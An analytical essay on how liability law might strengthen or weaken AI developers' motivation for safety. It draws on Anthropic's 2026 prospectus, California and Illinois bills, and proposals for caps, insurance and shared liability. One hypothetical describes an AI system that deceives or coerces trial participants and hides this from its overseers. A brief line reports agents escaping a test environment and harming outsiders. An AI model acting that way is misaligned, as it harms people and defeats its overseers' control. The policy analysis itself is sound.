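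Share sales complicate the record further. Anthropic announced on its website on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, so its leaders were preparing for a sale throughout the summer's incidents. A pause might have reassured investors who feared a scandal, but it might also have alarmed those who wanted growth. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in market value in two days, although shares later recovered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a share sale in 2026, citing safety.

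Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed intended to win over investors, and that large developers could shut out smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice. thezvi is unconvinced for another reason, and reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. That reading is consistent with the policy change in February. However, a sincere company might act the same way if it believed that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, so the statement does not establish whether Anthropic is sincere.

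Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that the company will lose money over a principle. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump announced that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September.

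Here the government punished Anthropic for keeping a commitment, and Anthropic still kept it. The refusal may have improved its standing with staff and some customers, but the company tells investors that the dispute could also lose it customers and damage its reputation. The case does not show what liability would do, because a penalty for keeping a principle can make people defend it more stubbornly, whereas damages for a careless release would encourage the same behavior as the principle. A refusal to sell for certain uses also does not show how long the company would test a model that it wants to sell.

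### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, so they have no direct way to force a release. But the founders still have to run a business that needs a great deal of money. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

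Anthropic's prospectus also gives investors no guarantee about the mission: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose." ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so they personally have less to gain from a quick release and less to lose from a court judgment. The financial loss from damages may therefore not influence them much.

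The prospectus describes decisions much like the one about the eight weeks of tests. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. The company warns that managing safety badly could hurt its brand, finances and operating results. On its own, this warning would look like the business frame that crowding theorists fear, because it presents a catastrophe as a threat to earnings.

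But a prospectus describes threats to earnings. American law requires a company to tell investors about important risks and can make it pay them if it leaves one out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, saying that such filings commonly contain long lists. The wording is therefore poor evidence of how executives talk when they decide on a release. The filing does show that liability can make a company write down dangers as well as hide them. Lawyers who fear a lawsuit by victims have a reason to keep a worrying test result off paper, but they also have a reason to disclose the danger, at least in general terms, because investors could sue if the company doesn't.

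Developers also had a financial reason to avoid catastrophic harm before any new statute. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's own business. A company that cared only about profit would have that reason to avoid a catastrophe even if no victim could ever sue. Good behaviour before a liability law therefore does not come entirely from intrinsic motivation, and some of it would survive even if liability crowded that motivation out.

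### How much of a catastrophe Anthropic could pay for

Anthropic warns investors that victims could sue it over harm its models cause and that its insurance may not be enough. It doubts that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could adequately cover a catastrophe. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that the company may be unable to insure some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all. Insurers are already moving to exclude some of these risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in insurers' filings for general liability policies across 49 states. Anthropic's insurance also did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

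With little insurance to draw on, victims would have to rely on what the company owns. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sale and a private placement with several technology companies raised another $107.3 billion. The table applies these sums to the $20 trillion catastrophe from the running example and shows how far w would have to fall from 0.28 before liability made the company less careful.

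| What victims could collect | Amount | Internalised share (s) | Fall in w required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $132 billion | 0.7% | 2% |
| The same plus all the money raised | $239 billion | 1.2% | 3% |
| Market value at the offer price | $1.1 trillion | 5.5% | 15% |

The last row is too optimistic, because a company that had just caused a catastrophe would not be worth $1.1 trillion. Much of that value comes from expected future profits, which would disappear when customers left. Suppliers with unpaid contracts could also claim part of what remained. The middle row may also be too optimistic, since some of the money could go to shareholders selling their own shares or be spent long before any accident. An internalised share of about 1 percent is more realistic than the 5 percent in the running example, and at that level even a slight loss of conscience would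 outweigh the effect of damages.

Anthropic could pay for $10 billion of harm in full out of its cash, so crowding out matters little for accidents of that size.

The filing also suggests that $200 million is a low estimate for the cost of a delay. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $10.3 billion for every eight weeks, and the company tells investors that new models drive its customers' usage. If it waited eight weeks to release a major model, it would lose about $200 million if the delay cost only 2 percent of that eight-week revenue, and more than $500 million if it cost 5 percent. At the higher figure, a company with w at 0.28 would skip the tests with or without liability, because even under liability it values them at no more than about $256 million.

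### What the companies asked of liability law

In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. It would have required developers to write safety plans, and an early version let the state's attorney general sue careless developers before anyone was harmed. Anthropic wrote to legislators in July, offering to support the bill if they removed most of the enforcement before harm, let companies decide what to put in their plans, and held companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Under this proposal, a court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its plan.

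Legislators made some of these changes. In August Amodei wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate these risks. Newsom vetoed it in September.

In its letters, Anthropic treats liability as compatible with a safety mission. It assumes that the threat of damages would lead companies to write better plans, and does not consider whether that threat might weaken the motivation of people who already wanted good plans. The proposal would have left engineers free to choose their own tests, which, according to Deci and Ryan's theory, should protect their motivation better than a detailed rule would.

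Anthropic also had selfish reasons to prefer this arrangement. An attorney general who can sue before any harm occurs can interfere with an upcoming release, whereas the company would owe damages only after a catastrophe, which may never happen and which it could not fully pay for. A company that already spends heavily on safety may also benefit from a law that makes its rivals do the same. The letters show what Anthropic was publicly willing to accept, but not that liability would have made it more careful.

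The companies took opposite sides again in 2026, when OpenAI supported Illinois SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. The bill proposed to protect developers from liability for catastrophes, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI later withdrew its support.

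The shield would reduce a merely careless developer's internalised share of a catastrophe to zero. If w stayed at 0.28, the company in the running example would still run its eight weeks of tests. The loss of deterrence would be greater for accidents only slightly above the bill's threshold. A company that would otherwise expect to pay the full cost of a $2 billion accident would expect to pay nothing, so its total weight on that harm would fall from 1 to 0.28. The bill would thus have removed liability for these smaller accidents, which it deters best, as well as for the larger catastrophes it deters poorly.

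The exception for recklessness could also have made companies more afraid of creating evidence against themselves. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger. A company could therefore lose its protection because of an engineer's memo about a dangerous test result, and it might be safer in court if it had never run the test. The duty to publish safety reports would have countered this only if the reports had to include such results.

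Executives could sincerely support such a shield on the basis of crowding theory. If they believed that damages would replace their colleagues' sense of duty with a financial calculation, they might want to keep lawyers away from release decisions. But executives who just did not want to pay would support the same bill, and its critics would assume that this was the motive. OpenAI's reason for withdrawing its support is also unclear. The company may have changed its mind about whether the shield was right, or it may have decided that supporting it was losing it too much goodwill.

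Neither company's position on liability is fully consistent with its other commitments. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' finances when they decide on safety, yet the company backed a bill that would have protected those finances after a catastrophe. Anthropic argued for accountability in the same year it gave up its pledge to pause. Two companies and two bills are too few to show whether companies with stronger missions support liability more.

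### The people who build the models

Crowding theory applies more directly to a developer's staff than to its charter, but researchers have only begun to study these employees. A 2024 paper predicts that sanctions will lower the motivation of people who develop AI. The paper does not test this prediction, so it gives a reason to look for crowding out but no evidence that it happens. The prediction may not hold for a statute that makes only the company pay, since engineers might not feel that the statute controls their work.

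A 2026 study examined how developers of AI agents prioritise risks, but priorities alone don't show motives. A developer may rank a danger highly because it troubles her, because customers complain about it or because her employer could be sued over it, and liability would affect each of these reasons differently. To detect whether liability crowds out other motives, a researcher would need to survey the same developers before and after a change in the law, and preferably also observe how they handle dangers that are unlikely to lead to liability.

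Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems do what their developers intend, put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Both chose to speak publicly, and their colleagues may be less worried. But if many engineers share their concern, Anthropic has a strong moral motivation for safety that financial liability could weaken.

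Those engineers may also have a financial stake in the company, unlike most participants in crowding experiments. A judgment that ruined Anthropic would make its employees' shares worthless, so a safety engineer who holds shares would lose money even though no victim would sue her personally. Anthropic's governance partly accounts for this incentive. According to thezvi, employees have a special class of shares for voting on certain matters, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

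Share ownership probably gives employees a stronger incentive to avoid delays than to prevent a catastrophe. If investors dislike a postponed release, the share price can fall the same day. A court might not award damages for years, and by then employees may have sold their shares. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days after the listing before they could sell freely, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day.

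## How the form of liability would change the effect

Two laws that cost a developer the same amount could affect its motives differently if one permits careless releases for a fee and the other condemns them. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. A parking meter charges a price, while a ticket for blocking a fire hydrant is a sanction.

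Damages can either strengthen or weaken a developer's commitment to safety. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) say a liability rule lets someone destroy another person's entitlement if he pays a set value for it. Under such a rule, a developer that compensated its victims in full would have done nothing forbidden. In *Expressive Law and Economics*, Cooter contrasts people who see a sanction as a price, and so as an outside constraint, with people who have made the obligation one of their own values. Crowding out shifts people from the second attitude to the first.

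Cooter (1999) explains in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* that prices and sanctions should also differ in amount, with a price equal to the victim's loss and a sanction greater than the wrongdoer's gain. In the running example, the company gains $200 million by skipping eight weeks of tests. If it were certain to pay a $201 million penalty for skipping them, it would run them even if it cared only about profit. The prospect of a $1 trillion judgment after a catastrophe gives it much less reason to run them, because the tests lower the probability of that judgment by only 4 in 100,000, which reduces its expected liability by $40 million.

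Cooter also doubts that money can be a fair price for a death, since no sum would make a parent indifferent to losing a child. He would instead set damages high enough to make people take the precautions their community expects, by dividing the cost of a precaution by the amount it reduces the risk. If the community expects the eight weeks of tests, damages would be $200 million divided by 0.00004, or $5 trillion, which is five times what the company is worth.

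### What makes damages look like a price

Under negligence, a finding of fault makes damages look like a sanction. Strict liability involves no blame, so crowding theory would predict that it would weaken a company's norms more. But in the laboratory game by Deffains and colleagues, concern for others rose at least as much under strict liability as under negligence, so the lack of blame may matter less than the theory implies.

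A fixed cap on damages makes them look more like a price, since executives can budget for the maximum. Insurance has the same effect because the company pays a premium every year, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

Punitive damages usually have the opposite effect. Most American states reserve them for conduct such as malice or fraud, and Cooter thinks they let judges and juries express anger at people who break a norm. Many insurance contracts exclude them, and some states forbid companies to insure against them, so the wrongdoer often has to pay. But juries get little guidance on the amount. Cooter reports awards ranging from a tenth of the compensatory damages to 410,000 times as much, and argues that such inconsistency obscures how serious the wrong was.

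Cooter warns that a law can discredit itself by setting a higher standard than people can sustain. If courts condemned developers for skipping tests that none of them could afford to run, executives might stop taking the condemnation seriously. He thinks courts risk little by comparison when they use punitive damages only to deter some wrongdoing. Crowding theorists would disagree, because they think even a modest penalty can weaken a norm.

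No researcher has yet observed AI developers under any of the main liability proposals, so predictions about how each would affect developers' motives are inferred from theory and from other settings.

### A cap as a licence fee

Trout would make developers strictly liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He would cap their liability, require them to carry insurance, and hold nobody else liable to the victims.

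This arrangement has three features of a price: no finding of fault, a known maximum and an annual premium. Executives might treat the premium as a licence fee that buys the right to release dangerous models, knowing the most that a catastrophe can cost them. The Haifa parents may have reasoned similarly once they learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. That experiment is the main evidence for this worry, but its fines were less than $3.

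If a cap weakened executives' concern for outsiders, it would leave little financial incentive to take the place of that concern. The table applies different limits to the $20 trillion catastrophe and assumes that any insurer passes its savings on through a lower premium. The last column shows how low the social-concern weight (w), which starts at 0.28, could fall before the company skipped the tests.

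| Most the developer could owe | Share of the harm | Expected damages the tests would save | Company skips the tests if w falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | $0 | 0.250 |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | $0.4 million | 0.250 |
| $200 billion | 1% | $8 million | 0.242 |
| $1 trillion (all it is worth) | 5% | $40 million | 0.211 |
| $5 trillion | 25% | $200 million | 0 |

If liability were capped at $200 billion, the company would skip the tests if w fell by 14 percent, hardly more than the 11 percent that would be enough with no liability. If liability were uncapped, w would have to fall by 25 percent.

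Trout replies that liability always has a ceiling, because no company can pay more than it has. He argues that if legislators set the cap well above that amount and require insurance, developers face more liability than they would without a cap. He adds that unlimited liability would make premiums prohibitive. He thinks raising the cap far beyond a figure like $200 billion would probably only make developers do less, rather than make them more careful.

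Trout gave that figure in 2024. Anthropic has since sold shares at a $1.1 trillion valuation, so a $200 billion cap would now be well below what the largest developers are worth. His reply still works in principle, but only if the cap grows with the companies' value.

A legal cap also differs from bankruptcy in what happens to the company afterwards. In bankruptcy, the founders could lose control, the employees could lose their shares, and the mission that some of them joined for could end. A company that owes $200 billion and is insured for that amount might stay in business, unless customers or legislators force it to close. A cap could therefore remove the fear of bankruptcy, which matters most to people who believe in the company.

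Weil objects to the cap for a different reason, which is that safety rules cannot replace the liability it removes. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes.

Making developers the only liable party could also make their business customers less careful. A bank that connected an AI agent to its payment system would owe nothing to outsiders if the agent caused a catastrophe, so its staff might come to see safety as the developer's problem. Trout would probably answer that developers are in the best position to prevent such harm. He cites research finding that users can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous.

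### Whether insurers would support safety staff

Compulsory insurance might strengthen the position of people inside an AI company who already care about safety. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Insurance replaces their optimistic guess with an insurer's estimate.

Trout does not discuss safety staff, but his argument extends to them. When the safety team asks for eight more weeks of testing, the sales department can dismiss it as excessive caution. If the insurer's engineers want the same test results, the team has an outside ally with money at stake. The best evidence for this effect is Short and Toffel's finding that industrial plants kept their promises to police themselves more often when regulators watched them closely.

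Lower premiums alone would rarely persuade the executives to run the tests, since under a $200 billion cap the tests would save the company only about $8 million in expected damages and cost it $200 million in sales. But an insurer could refuse to cover the model until the company had run the tests, and because insurance is compulsory, that refusal would block the release. This would be a prohibition rather than a price, so the executives could not pay to ignore the safety team.

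Trout concedes that insurers' usual tools, such as monitoring customers and charging riskier ones more, do not make customers as careful as society would want. Insurers can also fund safety research, advise customers and lobby for stricter regulation, but they often hold back because competitors would benefit too. He expects this obstacle to disappear with catastrophic AI risks, which are so large that insurers would have to pool their money and offer cover jointly.

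The cap would also weaken insurers' incentive to limit the damage from a catastrophe. An insurer that owes at most $200 billion loses the same amount in a $10 trillion catastrophe as in a $20 trillion one, so it would have no financial reason to lower the premium of a company that installed an emergency shutdown system to halve the damage. Insurers would therefore tend to support engineers who make catastrophes less likely more than engineers who make them less severe.

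### Charging for near misses

Weil would have developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When the system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, who each suffer a $100,000 loss.

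Ordinary damages would be $10 million. If the jury also found that releasing the system had risked a catastrophe with an expected harm of $2 billion, under Weil's proposal each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer would pay for that risk as well.

An extra award for the risk a system posed, on top of the damage it did, would make developers expect to pay for more of that risk. It would then matter less if liability weakened their conscience. If every system that posed such a risk first caused a small accident, developers would expect to pay for the whole risk, and they would take care even if they had no conscience left. If only one such system in ten did so, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for $2 billion of risk, or 10 percent. Courts could make up the difference by multiplying the award by ten, a correction that Cooter calls the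 rule of the reciprocal and recommends where wrongdoers expect to escape liability. In Weil's example, the extra award would then be $20 billion for an accident that did $10 million of damage.

Weil acknowledges that his scheme works poorly if small accidents rarely come before large ones, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent catastrophes. Crowding would make both problems worse. A developer that came to think of safety as avoiding punitive damages would concentrate on accidents likely to end up before a jury, and would need some other motive to look for dangers that no smaller accidents precede.

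It is less clear whether executives would see these awards as a price or a sanction. Weil would drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, because his awards are meant to charge for risk, not punish wrongdoing. Cooter argues that calling damages "punitive" when they only fill a gap in compensation confuses people, a criticism that applies to Weil's proposal. Executives might resent being punished for conduct nobody had found blameworthy, or they might learn to treat punitive damages as one more cost. They might also conclude from a $2 billion award for a $10 million accident that the public considers the risk very serious. But in the experiment by Friehe and colleagues, people inferred little from heavier penalties, so judges would have to explain the reason for the award.

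Weil would probably reply that society should not depend on developers' consciences. He sees the main problem as a lack of incentives, and if developers had to pay the full cost of the risk, their motives would hardly affect how careful they were. That answer is sound only to the extent that liability for near misses brings the share they pay close to 100 percent.

Weil's proposal also contains a tension between punitive damages and compulsory insurance. He wants insurers to act as a more cautious decision-maker, able to stop a release by refusing cover. But an insurer that could not cover punitive damages would worry about the $10 million and ignore the $2 billion. Legislators could require insurers to cover punitive damages too. Insurers would then have good reason to examine catastrophic risks, but the punitive damages would become part of the premium and look more like a price.

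### Making developers pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making a developer's competitors pay any damages from a catastrophe that the developer could not pay itself, rather than charging the developer beforehand. Each company's contribution would depend on how risky it was. Friedman modelled the scheme on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

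Suppose there are five developers, each worth $1 trillion, and one of them causes the $20 trillion catastrophe. It pays everything it has, the other four pay as much of the rest as they can, and all five go bankrupt. The victims recover a quarter of their losses instead of a twentieth. The tests would still save the first developer only $40 million in expected damages, but they would now save each of the others $40 million as well. The total is $200 million, which is what the tests cost, so the five could just about justify paying for them jointly even if none cared about the victims.

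Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have, that gives more coverage to members that adopt extra safety practices. He suggests an exemption from antitrust law so that companies could cooperate without risking prosecution.

Crowding theory gives some reason to expect that shared liability would improve safety norms. A safety team could ask what tests a rival runs, and the rival could not dismiss the question as none of the team's concern. Executives who wanted to delay a release would be more confident that other developers were also taking care. American nuclear utilities, which also share the cost of large accidents, built a strong system of peer review through INPO, but fear of losing public trust may have mattered more than shared liability.

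This form of liability could also weaken safety commitments. Executives at a careful company may feel that the law treats their company no better than a careless one, especially because Friedman suggests measuring risk by inputs such as computing power, the size of a company's models and its revenue from AI. Under that formula, a company could reduce its share of the bill by becoming smaller, but not by running eight more weeks of tests. A formula that counted tests, or a mutual insurer that rewarded them, would give the safety team more support.

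Friedman responds to the worry that companies will take more risks with other people's money by proposing that the developer at fault pay first, until it has nothing left. If its competitors still suspected it of recklessness, they would have more reason to watch it. But he allows exceptions, for instance to save a company that is uniquely able to prevent future harm. These exceptions are the riskiest part of the proposal from the point of view of crowding. Executives who sincerely believe their company is the safest developer could easily assume that the exception was meant for them, and would then have less reason than their rivals to fear a catastrophe. Friedman suggests that a rescued company could repay the money over time, which would at least make the rescue expensive.

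The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law. As Friedman says, companies have little reason to fear paying for a competitor if courts rarely hold that competitor liable.

### Holding developers to their own promises

A stronger version of Anthropic's 2024 proposal for California would treat a developer's published safety plan as the standard of reasonable care, so a company that failed to follow its own plan would be negligent.

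A rule that made a company liable for failing to follow its own safety plan looks more like a sanction than strict liability does, because a court would condemn the company for breaking its word. It should also feel less controlling to engineers than an outside rule, since they helped write the plan. If the sales department wanted an early release, the safety team could point out that the company had promised eight weeks of testing and would be at fault if it stopped at five.

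Negligence also gives a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe a stronger financial reason to run the tests than strict liability does. Suppose the probability of the catastrophe is 10 in 100,000 without the tests and 6 in 100,000 with them. Under strict liability, the tests would save a company worth $1 trillion $40 million in expected liability. Under negligence, they would save it $100 million, because a company that ran them would owe nothing even if the catastrophe happened. Cooter notes that such a jump in expected costs can make people meet a legal standard even when courts often fail to enforce it. The jump shrinks if victims have to prove that the tests would have prevented their accident.

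But a company can also avoid liability by promising less. Suppose one developer promises eight weeks of tests and runs seven, while another promises three and runs three. If a court asks only whether each kept its promise, the first is negligent and the second is not. Lawyers would advise the first developer to promise three weeks, or to replace the number with a phrase such as "appropriate testing". A larger penalty for breaking promises therefore gives companies more reason to keep them, but also less reason to make ambitious ones.

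No study shows how AI developers would respond, but related evidence makes the worry plausible. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers disliked written security recommendations because victims could later cite the ones a company had not followed. A published safety plan is a list of recommendations that a company makes to itself. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 without any law of this kind, so developers may already weaken promises that have become burdensome. A law that made them liable for breaking their promises could lead them to weaken those promises sooner.

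A less ambitious public commitment could also weaken safety work inside the company. Safety staff often rely on a published promise to remind executives of what the company stands for. Once lawyers have reduced it to what the company is sure to do anyway, staff can no longer use it in arguments about a difficult release, even if the executives care as much as before. New recruits would also learn from the reduced promise that safety means meeting a low target.

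Defenders of the idea could answer that a company would still want an ambitious plan to attract staff and customers. More importantly, a court that judged the plan's quality, as Anthropic proposed, could find that three weeks was itself careless. Judges could compare the plan with those of other developers, but that would help little if all of them cut their promises together. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum for all plans. They could also let companies publish more ambitious, legally non-binding goals separately.

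A minimum standard would not encourage developers to invent new precautions. Weil criticizes negligence liability in general for the same reason, arguing that it rewards only well-established safety practices. A developer's plan could include experimental work that no other company does, but the developer's lawyers would be wary of promising anything that might fail.

### Certification instead of lawsuits

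*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who choose to be certified by a private regulator be immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A government commission would license several of these regulators. Each would write its own safety standards and conduct yearly audits of the developers it certified.

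The protection is narrower than the one in Illinois SB 3444. A developer would lose it by breaking its regulator's rules, or by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would also remain liable if one of its models escaped from a test environment and harmed outsiders, as the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

For misuse, certification would largely replace the threat of damages with a standard. Executives would have no expected damages to weigh against lost sales, so crowding theory predicts that they would be less likely to shift from treating safety as an ethical question to treating it as a business one. An auditor would also tell engineers every year whether they were doing well. But a certificate can encourage people to stop once they have met the requirements. If the regulator required three weeks of tests and the safety team wanted eight, the team couldn't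 use the risk of a lawsuit to argue for the extra time.

Frakes and Jena's study of doctors is mildly reassuring, since the quality of care did not seem to fall when the legal standard was lowered. But if AI developers have weaker professional norms than doctors, the strictness of the private regulator will matter more in their case.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator they can find. Ball would therefore let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would strip all its clients of their protection at once. A careful developer would then have reason to avoid a regulator that certified careless developers. But the commission might hesitate to punish several companies for one company's accident, and Ball intends revocation only for serious misconduct.

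He would probably not accept that removing liability for misuse takes away a useful incentive. He points out that nobody sues a telephone company when a criminal uses its network for fraud, and he thinks advanced AI will become just as basic to the economy. In his view, making developers pay for whatever people do with a general form of intelligence would be like making them pay for the harms of civilisation. However, a telephone company does not usually know that delaying a product by eight weeks would prevent a particular massacre.

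Ball is willing to adjust the bargain, including by limiting the immunity to harm below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, courts could presume that a certified developer had been careful unless the victims proved otherwise, or the developer could lose its protection altogether. If it lost its protection, a $1 trillion company would again have to pay in full for a $2 billion accident, and damages work well for accidents of that size. It would still pay at most 5 percent of the harm from the $20 trillion catastrophe, but its regulator could still require the tests.
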